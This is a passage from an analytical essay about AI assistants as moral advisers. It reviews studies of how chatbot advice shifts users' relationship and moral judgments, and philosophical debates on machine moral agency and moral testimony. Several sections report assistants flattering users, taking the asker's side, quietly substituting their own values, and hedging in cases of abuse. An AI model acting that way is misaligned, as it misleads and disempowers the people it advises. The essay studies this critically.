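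People can also disagree about how bad a high rating is. Sharma and colleagues take values to be personal, for each individual to discover, so an assistant that substitutes its own judgment risks disempowering the user even if the advice is well-intentioned. Someone who thinks that moral questions have better and worse answers might care more about whether the verdict was right. If a woman describes being beaten and asks whether that is abuse, a clear yes is better than help exploring her perspective. The researchers partly allow for this, noting that patients depend on doctors in a similar way and that this does harm only if the doctor's decisions go against what the patient cares about.

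For that reason, they also searched for distortion that had actually happened. They found signs of false beliefs taking hold in 0.048 percent of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018 percent. Some people had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted and later told Claude they regretted it, which the summary illustrates with phrases such as "It wasn't me." They found no signs that users' moral judgment had been distorted.

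This is weak evidence that users' judgments aren't being distorted, because the method could detect a distorted judgment only if the user recognised it and told Claude so in the same conversation. A user who sends a message that offends her sister gets an angry reply within the hour, which gives her a reason to return and complain. A user who has absorbed someone else's view of her marriage gets no such signal, because the view feels like her own. If she comes to doubt it a year later, she is unlikely to reopen the old conversation to say so.

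The study's other dataset suggests that some cases exist. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. They report that conversations with signs of realised value judgment distortion got far fewer thumbs up than average, so the classifier must have found some, though they don't say how many.

All three kinds of conversation with only the potential for distortion, however, got more thumbs up than average. People apparently like it when an assistant makes a moral decision for them, at least until they regret the result. This fits the sycophancy experiments, in which people preferred affirming replies. But most people never rate a conversation, and the researchers can't know how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them.

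Moderate and severe potential became more common in the rated conversations over that year, rising sharply around June 2025. This was partly because more conversations concerned personal subjects, but the rate also rose within those subjects. The researchers could not tell whether new models, new users or greater willingness to confide in Claude explained the rest.

### Between the laboratory and daily life

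Sharma and colleagues could see what people asked in real life but not what they did afterwards. Luettgau and colleagues could follow up with participants, but had set the time, length and available subjects of the conversations themselves. Someone paid to discuss a relationship may have no decision to make that week, whereas someone who opens an assistant at midnight after a fight usually does. That person might be much easier to influence, or might only want to complain.

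Longer experiments come somewhat closer to ordinary use. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. People became more willing to act on its advice as the days passed. At first, they were less willing if the chatbot had instructions to personalise its replies. In the British trial, by contrast, personal details had made people more likely to follow advice. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model that seems to know too much too soon puts people off. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two personalised versions relied on memories of earlier conversations and had none on the first day. The instructions themselves may have made the chatbot's advice less appealing.

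The five days may also have affected whom people wanted to ask. Participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice in two of the three groups, but not in the group whose chatbot had a profile based on a survey. Every group used a chatbot, so the decline could have another cause, such as answering the same questions twice. The results support only a difference between the groups, which was clear for experts but borderline for friends.

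In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, people with the affirming chatbot expressed stronger intentions to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. That advice was also less considerate of others and more focused on the user. This combination is worrying, particularly because the researchers had picked topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as refusing to help someone. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to seek advice from the affirming chatbot as from close friends and family. However, people may not act on their intentions, and both studies assigned participants a chatbot and a schedule.

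### Accounts from people who asked on their own

In interviews, people can describe how they used a chatbot's advice in their own lives and what came of it, but only as they remember it. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle difficult situations with partners, friends and relatives.

Many users described benefits, such as calming down before they replied to someone, thinking about their own part in a quarrel, and getting explanations of the other person's behaviour that they hadn't considered. Some said they had become more empathetic. Others worried about losing their own way of speaking or began to doubt themselves. About half saw little or no effect on the relationship. Some of those the chatbot had helped came to use it less because they had learned to handle such situations themselves,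 which is close to what Lara and Deckers hoped a Socratic assistant would achieve.

Several users had turned to AI because they expected it to be impartial, whereas they said friends always take your side. This confidence may be misplaced, because assistants often side with the person who asks, and a user who has told only her own side will find that hard to notice. A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study of young American adults, said that people give AI only "a small snapshot" of what is going on. The researchers add that when someone works through a conflict privately with a chatbot, the other person has fewer chances to respond.

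*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions, found similarly mixed accounts. Some people said that talking through an ethical dilemma helped them get past their first emotional reaction. Another person described a friend who spent hours a day with ChatGPT and had stopped coming along to Buddhist centres at weekends. These accounts don't show how common such experiences are, because people with something striking to report are more likely to post.

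*Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) concludes from an experiment that practice with a language model can improve how people treat one another, but the system it tested was built for training. In the experiment, 968 people tried to comfort a chatbot that played someone in trouble, such as a worker passed over for promotion. The experiment tested personalised feedback on their responses from a second model acting as a coach. When an assistant tells a user whether she was right in a quarrel, she gets much less practice at responding to another person's trouble.

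Nobody seems to have recorded real requests for moral advice and then followed the same people to see what they did. Such a study should be possible. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 300 people obtained their chat histories under European data protection law, donated them to the researchers and filled out a survey. Researchers could collect chat histories the same way, pick out conversations about a conflict, and ask each user what they did next and whether they still agree with the advice. They could repeat the questions some months later and, with the user's permission, also ask someone else who knows about the conflict, such as a sister.

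## Whether an assistant that gives moral advice is a moral agent

Some people in the study by Sharma and colleagues treated Claude as a moral authority, letting it decide who was right and wrong in their own relationships. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine that gives such verdicts is a moral agent. In the usual sense, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be held responsible for what it does. Ordinary adults are moral agents, while toddlers and thermostats are not.

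Suppose a man tells an assistant that he joked about his brother's divorce at a family dinner and asks whether he did anything wrong. The assistant replies that he owes his brother an apology. Some definitions would count the assistant as a moral agent and others would not, mainly because they differ in how much of a mind they require.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) restates Moor's 2006 classification of ethical agents. The weakest kind, an ethical impact agent, is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, such as a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that has to pay out the right amount. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many kinds of situation and work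 out what should be done, even when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and it has consciousness, free will and intentionality (its thoughts are about things).

The assistant is an ethical impact agent once its reply makes the man call his brother or puts him off calling. It is an implicit ethical agent because its developer trained it to follow certain moral principles. It is less clearly an explicit one. It identified the joke as the hurtful part of a story that no programmer had seen, and it can explain why the joke matters even if the man meant no harm. By Moor's summary, an explicit ethical agent need only have general principles or act as if it had them, and the assistant does act that way. In 2007, Moor called such agents futuristic and thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense, but a current assistant can tell without being told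 why a joke about a divorce might hurt.

But Moor also describes explicit ethical agents as acting from ethics, not merely in accordance with it. Acting from ethics depends on what produces the behaviour, so behaving as if one had principles doesn't establish it. He suggests comparing a machine's decisions with people's or, better, asking for its justifications and judging those. Assistants do well on the second test, since people rated GPT-4o's moral advice above a professional ethicist's. But that test is too easy for a system that can argue equally well for the opposite verdict. The man would learn more by changing a detail, such as adding that his brother had made the same joke all evening, and checking whether the verdict changes as the assistant's stated reasons imply it should.

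Moor doesn't think an explicit ethical agent needs consciousness or free will. A chess program plays chess without either. The comparison is limited because everyone can see who won a chess game, but people who disagree about a moral question, such as one about an apology, may also disagree about how to tell who is right.

### Agency without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) count something as an agent if it is interactive (it changes state in response to a stimulus), autonomous (it can change state without one) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes state). Whether something meets these criteria depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to look at. In their account, an agent is a moral agent if its actions can be good or evil, even if it has no free will or mental states and is not responsible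 for what it does.

The assistant is clearly interactive, because its reply depends on what the man wrote. Whether it is also autonomous and adaptable depends on the level at which it is described. If the man looks only at the messages, the assistant doesn't seem autonomous, because it does nothing until he writes. It does seem autonomous to an engineer who watches it produce a reply, because it changes state hundreds of times after a single message. If the man asks it to be blunter and all its later replies are blunt, it seems adaptable to him, because it appears to have changed its rules. The engineer sees the same fixed numerical weights applied to a longer text. The assistant can therefore be an agent under one description and not under another, and Floridi and Sanders accept that consequence.

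They also propose a threshold for moral quality. An agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the threshold forbids advice that encourages cruelty, and an assistant violates it independently in one reply out of 10,000. The chance that 100,000 replies all respect it is 0.9999 to the power 100,000, or about 1 in 22,000. By this standard, almost any widely used assistant would count as evil, and so would most people who give a lot of advice. The threshold suits a simple program with a few measurable outputs much better than an assistant used by millions of people.

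An obvious objection to Floridi and Sanders's definition is that it changes the subject. People who ask whether an assistant is a moral agent often want to know whether it can be blamed for bad advice, and the definition deliberately leaves that open. Floridi and Sanders also acknowledge a drawback, which is that their approach enlarges the class of moral agents to include animals and organisations. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to know where harm comes from.

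### Johnson's moral entities

Johnson (2006), in *Computer systems*, keeps the traditional requirement of a mind and concludes that computers fail it. She takes five conditions for action from contemporary philosophy:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, including an "intending to act".
2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
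3. The internal state causes this outward event.
4. The event has an effect in the world.
5. The effect falls on someone or something that it can help or harm.

The assistant meets the last four conditions. Its internal states cause words to appear on the man's screen, and if he apologises as a result, both brothers may be better off. Johnson's objection concerns the first condition, specifically the requirement of intending to act. She imagines two men, John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary, but only John shoots her. The difference is that John formed an intention to act, which Johnson attributes to his freedom. She argues that computers have no such freedom.

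One reply is that neural networks can behave in ways their programmers did not determine. Johnson answers that we cannot know whether this resembles human freedom, which she admits is mysterious, in the way that matters for morality. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it does not justify her conclusion that computers can never be moral agents on their own, because if we cannot know whether the resemblance exists, we cannot rule it out.

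Johnson's positive proposal, which does not depend on that step, is that a computer is a moral entity because people designed it to behave in certain ways and other people use it for their purposes. A landmine that kills a child years after a war has no intentions, yet it isn't morally neutral like a falling rock. The explanation of the death includes the mine's designer, the soldiers who laid it and the mine itself. Johnson says the same of a program that learns to break into computers by methods its designer can't predict. The unpredictability only means that the designer and user are taking a greater risk.

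This fits the apology well. The developer trained the assistant to give advice, the man told one side of the story and asked for a verdict, and the assistant gave one. If the advice is bad, any of the three could be at fault, and the developer and the man are people or groups of people who can answer for it.

### Advising, judging and acting

An assistant that tells a man to apologise has judged and advised, but it hasn't acted. Judging is reaching a verdict on what is right, advising is giving that verdict to someone else, who decides what to do, and acting is carrying out the decision. An assistant with access to the man's email could do all three by concluding that he was wrong, recommending an apology and sending one without asking him.

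Some definitions require an artificial moral agent to make moral decisions and act on them. By that standard, a chatbot that only gives advice is not an agent, because the user makes the decision and can ignore the reply or ask someone else. Moor's subject is broader and includes computers that serve as ethical advisors. He also distinguishes a machine's competence to make a decision from its right to make it. A robot might be good at choosing a person's next meal, but that person could still reasonably want to choose it.

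The objection that users remain free to decide is weaker if they mostly adopt the verdicts they hear. In the trolley experiments, opposite advice reversed the majority's judgment. If the man would apologise when the assistant says he should and stay silent when it says he needn't, the outcome depends on the assistant just as it would if the assistant made the decision. The philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, makes a related point about technology in general, calling technological artifacts "active mediators" that help to shape what people perceive and do.

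However, influence alone doesn't make something an agent. If a man tosses a coin to decide whether to apologise, the coin determines what he does, but nobody thinks it is an agent. The argument from practical effect shows that an adviser deserves as much moral scrutiny as a decision-maker, but not that the adviser is an agent.

A better reply is that giving advice is an action. If a friend told the man that his brother deserved to be humiliated, people could blame the friend even though the man made up his own mind. Human advisers are still moral agents when someone else makes the final decision, so the advisory role doesn't disqualify an assistant. If an assistant isn't a moral agent, the reason must be some other difference between its statement and the friend's.

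### Whether an assistant holds the view it states

One possible difference is that the friend means what he says, while the assistant only produces text. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that moral responsibility requires the ability to commit oneself to things, which language models lack. To make a commitment, an agent must have thoughts that mean something to it and be able to regard its actions as its own. A thermometer that reads 22°C seems to be about the temperature, but only because people read it that way. A wrong reading means that the thermometer is broken, not that it has made a mistake about the temperature. On this view, "you owe your brother an apology" means something to the man but nothing to the assistant.

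Keshet adds, correctly, that drawing tokens at random is not a way of choosing. But this doesn't settle much, because a developer can turn the temperature down until the randomness practically disappears, and the question of whether the assistant means what it says would remain.

Keshet's account of training is more doubtful. Keshet describes only next-token prediction and says that sampling plays no part in training, leaving out the later stage in which developers adjust a model using ratings of its own replies. Because of that stage, the model has learned more than which words usually follow which, though this doesn't prove that the assistant understands anything.

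Inconsistent answers are further evidence against moral agency. Keshet gives the example of a model that says people ought to keep their promises, later justifies breaking them, and cannot reconcile the two positions or treat either as authoritative. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that models can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives. If the man asked again tomorrow and the assistant said he had done nothing wrong, it would be natural to conclude that the assistant never had a view about his joke.

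But people also judge the same dilemma differently from one week to the next, and the wording of a question affects their answers, though less than it affects those of many models. Nobody concludes from this that people have no moral views. Perfect consistency wouldn't show that the assistant had a moral view either, since a good thermometer is also consistent. Keshet's argument depends on the further claim that a model can't sort out its contradictions. Within one conversation, an assistant that is shown its two statements about promises can usually withdraw one or explain when each applies. Across separate conversations, it often has no record of the other statement, whereas a person can at least remember contradicting himself and be embarrassed.

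Several definitions of moral agency don't require conviction. Moor's explicit ethical agents need only act as if they had principles, and Floridi and Sanders require no mental states. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) proposes criteria specifically for language models, on the grounds that earlier discussions assumed machines with transparent rules. Its main concern is whether the system's observable behaviour reliably approximates human moral action, whatever goes on inside. By that standard, inconsistency is a sign that the system is unreliable rather than insincere.

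*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) takes a position between these and Keshet's. Semler sets demanding standards and calls Floridi and Sanders's criteria highly revisionary, but she denies that a moral agent has to feel anything. On her account, it needs four capacities: to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality. A machine that had never felt pain could know that people want to avoid it, recognise when someone is suffering, and change its plans for that reason. Critics object that without some experience of pleasure and pain, it couldn't really grasp why suffering matters. Semler replies that people understand why it is wrong to harm an octopus without knowing what an octopus's pain is like. She concedes that people do have feelings of their own, so her human examples can't prove that understanding is possible without any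 feeling.

Semler writes that "simple chatbots" still don't qualify, which leaves open whether the best current assistants do. Her third capacity, responding to moral reasons, is partly testable, because an agent that has it would decide differently if the morally relevant facts were different. The assistant should change its verdict on learning that the brother had asked for jokes about his divorce, and keep it when the same story is told in the third person. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models often fail the second half of this test. Even an assistant that passed both halves would need something like beliefs and intentions to satisfy Semler, and philosophers disagree about whether the right pattern of behaviour is enough to count as having them.

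### Accepting a moral verdict on someone's word

Even if the assistant is not an agent, there may be something wrong with how the man uses it. Suppose its verdict is correct, but he believes it only because the assistant said so. Philosophers call a moral claim given without reasons pure moral testimony. Two influential papers on it appeared in 2009, Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* and Sarah McGrath's *The puzzle of pure moral deference*. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and McGrath both argue that acting on a moral belief held only out of deference cannot be morally worthy.

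Relying on others' word about moral questions can seem wrong, which is puzzling because people rely on it for nearly everything else. Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, happily lets his phone direct him to a restaurant. He then imagines an app called Google Morals that answers any moral question correctly, and finds that relying on it seems wrong in a way that relying on a map does not.

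In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains the difference by distinguishing knowledge from understanding. The man may know that he owes an apology, but he understands why only if he can follow someone else's explanation and give one in his own words. He must also be able to draw the conclusion from the reasons and give the reasons for the conclusion, both in this case and in similar ones. If he knows only the verdict, he may well make the same sort of joke next month about his cousin losing her job.

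Understanding also affects the moral worth of what a person does. Kant contrasted a shopkeeper who gives correct change out of duty with one who does so out of self-interest. Hills adds a third, who gives correct change because someone told him it was right. His motive is decent, but he isn't responding to the reasons that make it right. Similarly, a man who has only been told that he owes an apology can't fully give one, because "I'm told that I owe you an apology" is hardly an apology in the way that "I'm sorry I humiliated you" is.

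None of this shows that the man who made the joke should have ignored the verdict. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a reply to Hills, grants that testimony gives knowledge without understanding but points out that something can be less than ideal without being bad. Hills herself accepts that some people would do better to find someone to tell them what to do. One of her examples, from Karen Jones, is Peter, who opposes sexism but is bad at recognising it. When women tell him that a man is sexist, he should probably believe them even if he can't see why. The man who made the joke may be in Peter's position, because people judge their own quarrels badly.

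Others doubt that understanding is the right explanation. Howell describes Ursula, who reliably does and feels the right thing but can't explain her reasons, and who seems more admirable than a brilliant theorist who gets his basic values from an app. Howell thinks the trouble with deference is that the resulting belief is cut off from the rest of a person's character. The theorist might believe that he owes his brother an apology but feel no regret. Paulina Sliwa, whose argument Hills summarises, thinks the examples seem odd only because they involve people who don't know basic moral truths, questions so controversial that no source is reliable, or people avoiding responsibility.

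### When the source is a machine

Howell defines deference as basing a belief on someone's believing the same thing. If Keshet is right that assistants believe nothing, the man isn't strictly deferring to the assistant. He is using it as an instrument, perhaps one that indicates what the people who wrote and rated its training text would think. But the defect that Hills and Howell describe is in the man, so it remains when a chatbot replaces the priest. Howell gives the example of an amnesiac who finds out that he used to think abortion was wrong and adopts the belief again on that basis, which seems just as odd as taking it from another person.

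The sources do differ in how much the man can find out about them. Howell stipulates that the app is reliable, and people can often judge a friend from years of experience. The man has much less evidence about an assistant, although he can ask it the same question in a new chat and see whether it gives the same verdict, which he can't do with a friend.

Assistants tend to favour the person who asks, so how far the man should trust a verdict also depends on whether it goes against him. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant tells users to apologise in 50 percent of the cases where they should and in 5 percent of those where they needn't. If the man starts out undecided, being told to apologise should raise his confidence that he owes an apology from 50 to 91 percent, while being cleared should lower it only to about 34 percent. On these figures, he has good grounds to believe a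 verdict against him but only weak grounds to believe one in his favour, though neither verdict helps him understand what he did.

Assistants also seldom offer pure testimony, because they usually give reasons. Hills does not object to moral advice that a person assesses critically, and an assistant will keep explaining as long as the man keeps asking. He is still deferring, though, if he believes the advice because the assistant gave it rather than because of its reasons. The trolley experiments suggest this may happen, since advice without an argument influenced people as much as advice with one.

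Howell thinks some kinds of deference are worse than others. Relying on someone's knowledge of the facts is harmless. Asking a priest to apply values you share with him is somewhat troubling, and more so if you don't know which values he is applying. Taking a basic value from someone else is the most troubling. The advisor that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed would fall near the middle of this scale, because it would work from the user's own principles. A general-purpose assistant can fall anywhere on the scale, and users can't easily tell where. A user may think the assistant has applied his own idea of family loyalty when it has supplied a different one.

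### Which definitions assistants meet

The table applies each definition to the assistant that told the man to apologise.

| What the definition requires | Does the assistant meet it? |
|---|---|
| Actions with ethical consequences | Yes |
| Ethical considerations built into the design | Yes |
| Working out what should be done in varied situations | Yes, if acting as if it had principles is enough |
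| Interactivity, autonomy and adaptability | Depends on the level of description |
| Intentional action, moral concepts, responsiveness to reasons and understanding, but not consciousness | Disputed |
| Commitments that the agent regards as its own | Disputed, though Keshet says no |
| An intending to act that arises from freedom | Johnson says no, and nobody knows how to test it |
| Consciousness, intentionality and free will together | Nobody has shown that it does |

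Better evidence could narrow some of these disputes. Researchers can test most of the abilities on Hills's list by asking an assistant to explain a verdict and then judge a series of slightly different cases. If its verdicts were consistent with its explanations and unaffected by irrelevant changes of wording, there would be a much stronger case that it has moral understanding in Semler's sense. No such test would satisfy Johnson, who judges moral agency by where the behaviour comes from.

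## Whether widespread use settles the question of building

Philosophers were arguing about whether to build artificial moral agents several years before ChatGPT. Machine ethicists, who study how to give machines moral reasoning, had offered various reasons for building them. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) examined seven of these reasons, rejected them all, and called for a moratorium on selling such machines. Formosa and Ryan answered them point by point in *Making Moral Machines* and concluded that people should keep building moral machines for some purposes.

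| Reason for building | Objection | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Such machines are inevitable | Machines can work in hospitals and armies without having a moral role there | Some machines, such as self-driving cars, face moral choices too fast for a person to step in |
| They would prevent harm | Ordinary safety features do that, like the guard on a lawnmower | Safety features can't settle whose safety comes first |
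| Machines are becoming too complex to predict | Limit where they operate, as with AlphaGo, which only plays the game of Go | Keeping cars in special zones would leave people elsewhere with more dangerous human drivers |
| They would earn public trust | Nobody can expect a machine to be both unpredictable and trustworthy | Moral reasoning could raise or lower trust, depending on the machine and its use |
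| They would refuse immoral uses | It is often unclear which uses are immoral | A machine that can weigh the question does better than one that can't |
| They would reason better than people | This assumes a known standard of moral truth, and people could lose their own moral skills | In an emergency, a machine has time to weigh what a human driver can't |
| Building them would teach us about morality | Ethical theories have little to do with how people actually reason | One medical program led its makers to a principle that nobody had stated before |

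### Machines that have to decide

The dispute over inevitability was about whether a machine that works in a morally charged setting also has a moral role there. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins give the example of Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls and estimates from the caller's breathing and speech whether someone is having a heart attack. Lives depend on it, but it only informs the operator, who makes the decision and carries the responsibility. They add that if every machine that could harm someone needed moral reasoning, kettles and alarm clocks would need it too.

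Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only has to be safe. Their main counterexample is a self-driving car that must either carry on and kill several people or swerve and kill one. Better brakes would make such cases rarer, but when one occurs, the car has to put somebody's safety first. They also cite a robot nurse without enough medicine for everyone and a care robot whose patient refuses her pills. In their view, a machine needs moral judgment when it faces such a choice and handing the decision to a human would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

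Their best argument for building, that the machine must decide because nobody else can, gives little support to the chatbots that people ended up using. The woman who missed her sister's wedding has days to think about what to do, and the machine could leave the choice to her. Formosa and Ryan expect that people will often want to make decisions that aren't urgent themselves, perhaps with a machine as one of their advisors.

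The hope that machines would reason better than people applies more directly to moral advice. Some machine ethicists imagined tireless, impartial judges that would give the same answer every time. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that such consistency benefits the public only if people already know which answers are right. They also suspect that good moral judgment may require emotions. Current assistants haven't been consistent, and many have taken the user's side.

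Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also worry about "moral deskilling", the philosopher Shannon Vallor's term for the loss of moral skill in people who leave moral decisions to machines. Formosa and Ryan answer that a single moral machine in a laboratory deskills nobody, and that the danger arises only if such machines become widespread and people hand over much of their moral work. That answer was fair when the machines were experiments, but it is weaker now that many people use them. Formosa and Ryan advise caution in that situation, so widespread use does not settle the question in favour of building.

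### The argument from existing use

Now that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose assistants, someone could argue that events have closed the debate:

1. A system that gives moral verdicts on which people act is an artificial moral agent in the sense that mattered to the debate.
2. Such systems are in mass use.
3. The question of whether to build something lapses once it exists and people widely rely on it.

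If all of this is true, asking whether to build artificial moral agents is like asking whether to invent the telephone.

Whether the debate over building artificial moral agents covers chatbots depends partly on how the term is defined. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins limit it to robots that reason morally "without the direct real time input from a human user". A chatbot answers a message that a user has just typed, so on a strict reading it falls outside their definition. Formosa and Ryan are less clear. They include advisors and conversation bots among the systems they discuss, and they list a program that advises doctors as an early example of a potential moral agent. But they deny that another advisory system, Corti, is one because it "merely advises humans". Fossa, Neely and colleagues (2019), in a joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, use the term more broadly. They also apply it to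 machines designed only to avoid unethical consequences, which would include most chatbots.

It is more useful to ask whether the original worries apply to assistants. Corti estimates a probability and leaves the operator to decide what matters, but an assistant that answers "Was I wrong?" also supplies a view of what matters. The user has given it the kind of moral role that van Wynsberghe and Robbins thought machines did not need. Their concerns about lost skills, misplaced trust and the lack of an agreed standard all apply to advice. It is therefore reasonable to say that assistants are what the debate was about, but anyone who says so must also answer these objections.

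Assistants are clearly in mass use, but it is less clear that moral advice is a mass use of them. Explicit questions about relationships make up only one or two percent of use, though the total is enormous. Landes and colleagues conclude that people are relatively unlikely to go to a language model for moral advice. They cite the OpenAI usage study and their own participants, most of whom denied that the chatbot had affected their answers. But people who dislike the idea of being influenced by a chatbot may still ask one for advice.

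Relying on an assistant for moral advice also means more than using it. Someone relies on it if she would be worse off without it, and many users would presumably just have asked a friend. The small share creates another problem for the argument. If users ask for a moral verdict in few conversations, a company could stop giving verdicts without changing most of its product.

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that widespread use settles the question of building. Governments banned leaded petrol even though most of the world's cars had once run on it. Formosa and Ryan, who want to build moral machines, concede that an outcome is not worth favouring just because it is inevitable, and the same must be true of an outcome that has already happened. The spread of chatbots also doesn't prove that they were inevitable, since companies chose to release them and could have released something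 narrower.

Developers also keep changing the models they release. ChatGPT advised people on the trolley problem in December 2022 but had stopped taking sides by the following May. Anthropic retrained Claude on relationship advice, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o. With each new model, a developer decides again whether it should give moral verdicts and what kind, so some version of the question of whether to build a moral advisor comes up several times a year.

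The moratorium that van Wynsberghe and Robbins proposed covered sales of the machines but not research on them, so it could in principle apply to products that already exist. However, it was limited to robots "claiming to have ethical reasoning skills", and companies sell assistants as help with almost anything. A regulator who had adopted it in 2018 might have had no grounds to stop ChatGPT. The pair's other recommendation, to call such machines "safe" instead of "moral", could have made the products even harder to bring under the moratorium.

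Widespread use does change what people would lose if assistants were withdrawn. Some people told Claude that they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. Withdrawing an assistant now would take advice away from them, which refusing to build one in 2018 would not have done. That is a good reason to be careful about withdrawal and to ask what would replace the advice. It makes stopping harder to justify but does not rule it out.

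### No reply without a moral effect

A better defence of the argument from existing use is that a company that gave up moral advice would have to make its assistant decline moral questions or set out both sides, and those replies influence people too. If every possible reply has some moral effect, the only way to avoid it would be to withdraw general assistants altogether, including for people who just want help with a spreadsheet.

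Cautious replies are not neutral. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) compared four models' advice with the advice Reddit users endorsed on 11,565 posts from a relationship forum. The models identified many of the same problems as the commenters but were much less likely to tell the poster to act on them. The gap was widest where commenters agreed most. On those high-agreement posts that involved abuse or threats to safety, the models recommended leaving about half as often as commenters did, and their replies still contained a good deal of hedging and validation.

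Suppose a woman writes that her boyfriend reads her messages and has twice shoved her. The assistant calls this controlling, tells her that her feelings are valid and suggests that she reflect on what she needs. Although it hasn't told her to stay, she could easily conclude that the situation is less urgent than it is. Her reaction is a guess, since van Nuenen measured replies and not their effects on readers. The forum is also a demanding comparison, because van Nuenen chose it for its unusually clear and concentrated moral views. Its members may sometimes be too quick to recommend a break-up, but that seems less likely to explain the difference between their advice and the assistant's when someone is in danger.

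Other evidence supports this. In the British experiment on feminism, the version of GPT-4o without an assigned position still shifted opinions, and Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot partly because people often read neutrality as approval. An assistant can have such effects without being a moral agent. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the theory of Jürgen Habermas, who thinks people settle moral questions by exchanging reasons as equals. The paper denies that chatbots are proper partners in such an exchange, because they adapt to the user's input without reflecting on their own norms, but holds that they still affect users' ability to take part in one.

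All this shows that every reply has some influence, but not that all replies have the same influence. A doctor can't avoid affecting a patient's decision about surgery, but she can choose whether to lay out the options or press for one. A chatbot that refuses to answer might sway users far less than one that gives a verdict.

The defence is also too broad. Sermons, horoscopes and search results affect people's moral judgments, but nobody thinks that makes a search engine an artificial moral agent. The idea that every machine capable of harm needs moral reasoning is too broad in the same way. If any moral effect is enough, nearly everything counts as an artificial moral agent, and it no longer matters much whether anyone should build one.

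### Advising better or stopping

Many researchers now take the existence of machine advisors as given and ask how they should advise. Snoswell and colleagues argue that it has become critical to evaluate the moral competence of language models because companies and users increasingly deploy them as moral advisors and as autonomous agents that make ethical decisions. *Black Box Deployed* proposes ten criteria for such systems, including sensitivity to context, openness to correction and "moral imagination". Its stated aim is to manage the effects of tools that already shape people's decisions.

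Critics object that people disagree about ethics, or that it is unclear whether a machine should put a patient's health above her freedom to choose. Formosa and Ryan reply that these problems concern how to build the machine, not whether to build it. That is often right, but working out how to build something can also show that it should not be built yet, or not for a particular setting. *Black Box Deployed* allows for that conclusion, because it says a system should behave reliably before anyone deploys it. Since several of the paper's criteria are, by its own account, difficult to measure with current tools, a company that took this threshold seriously would have trouble showing that its assistant had met it.

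Opponents see the combination of influence and inconsistency as a reason to stop building chatbots that give moral advice. In their first paper, Krügel and colleagues conclude from this combination that ChatGPT "threatens to corrupt" users' moral judgment. Scientific American's *Please Don't Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites the same kind of inconsistency in urging users not to seek such advice.

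A simple model helps show when this combination does harm. Suppose a person thinking alone reaches the right verdict with probability h, the assistant gives the right verdict with probability a, and she adopts its verdict with probability w and otherwise keeps her own. Her chance of being right is then (1 − w) × h + w × a, so the advice changes it by w × (a − h). The advice improves her chance if the assistant is more reliable than she is and reduces it if the assistant is less reliable, and greater influence makes either effect larger.

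Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 percent of people judge a moral question correctly on their own, and that 40 percent of those who ask an assistant adopt its answer. If the assistant answers as if by coin toss, 62 of every 100 people who ask will end up right, compared with 70 who think alone. Now suppose the developer makes the assistant perfectly consistent on this question without knowing which answer is correct. If it settles on the right answer, 82 people will be right, and if it settles on the wrong one, only 42 will. If both are equally likely, the average is still 62. Consistency replaces a certain loss of 8 correct judgments with an even chance of gaining 12 or losing 28, much as van Wynsberghe and Robbins's objection would suggest. It is still worth having, because a consistent error is easier to find and correct than a random one.

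The model leaves out a good deal. People seem to reject advice when the reasons for it are absurd, which should protect them from some of the worst errors. An assistant that sides with users will often repeat the verdict they already held, which makes them more confident but no more likely to be right. On contested questions, nobody can say what the right verdict is, so neither a nor h can be measured. It may also be fairer to compare the assistant's advice with a friend's, which can be biased and inconsistent too.

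The case for stopping is therefore strongest in settings where an assistant's judgment is known to get worse. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports experiments where morally irrelevant material shifted models' judgments. Negative material had the largest effect, making models choose less moral actions and disapprove more of other people's behaviour. The paper advises developers to be particularly careful about settings such as mental counselling, where users often express negative feelings, and compares this advice to telling recovering alcoholics to avoid bars.

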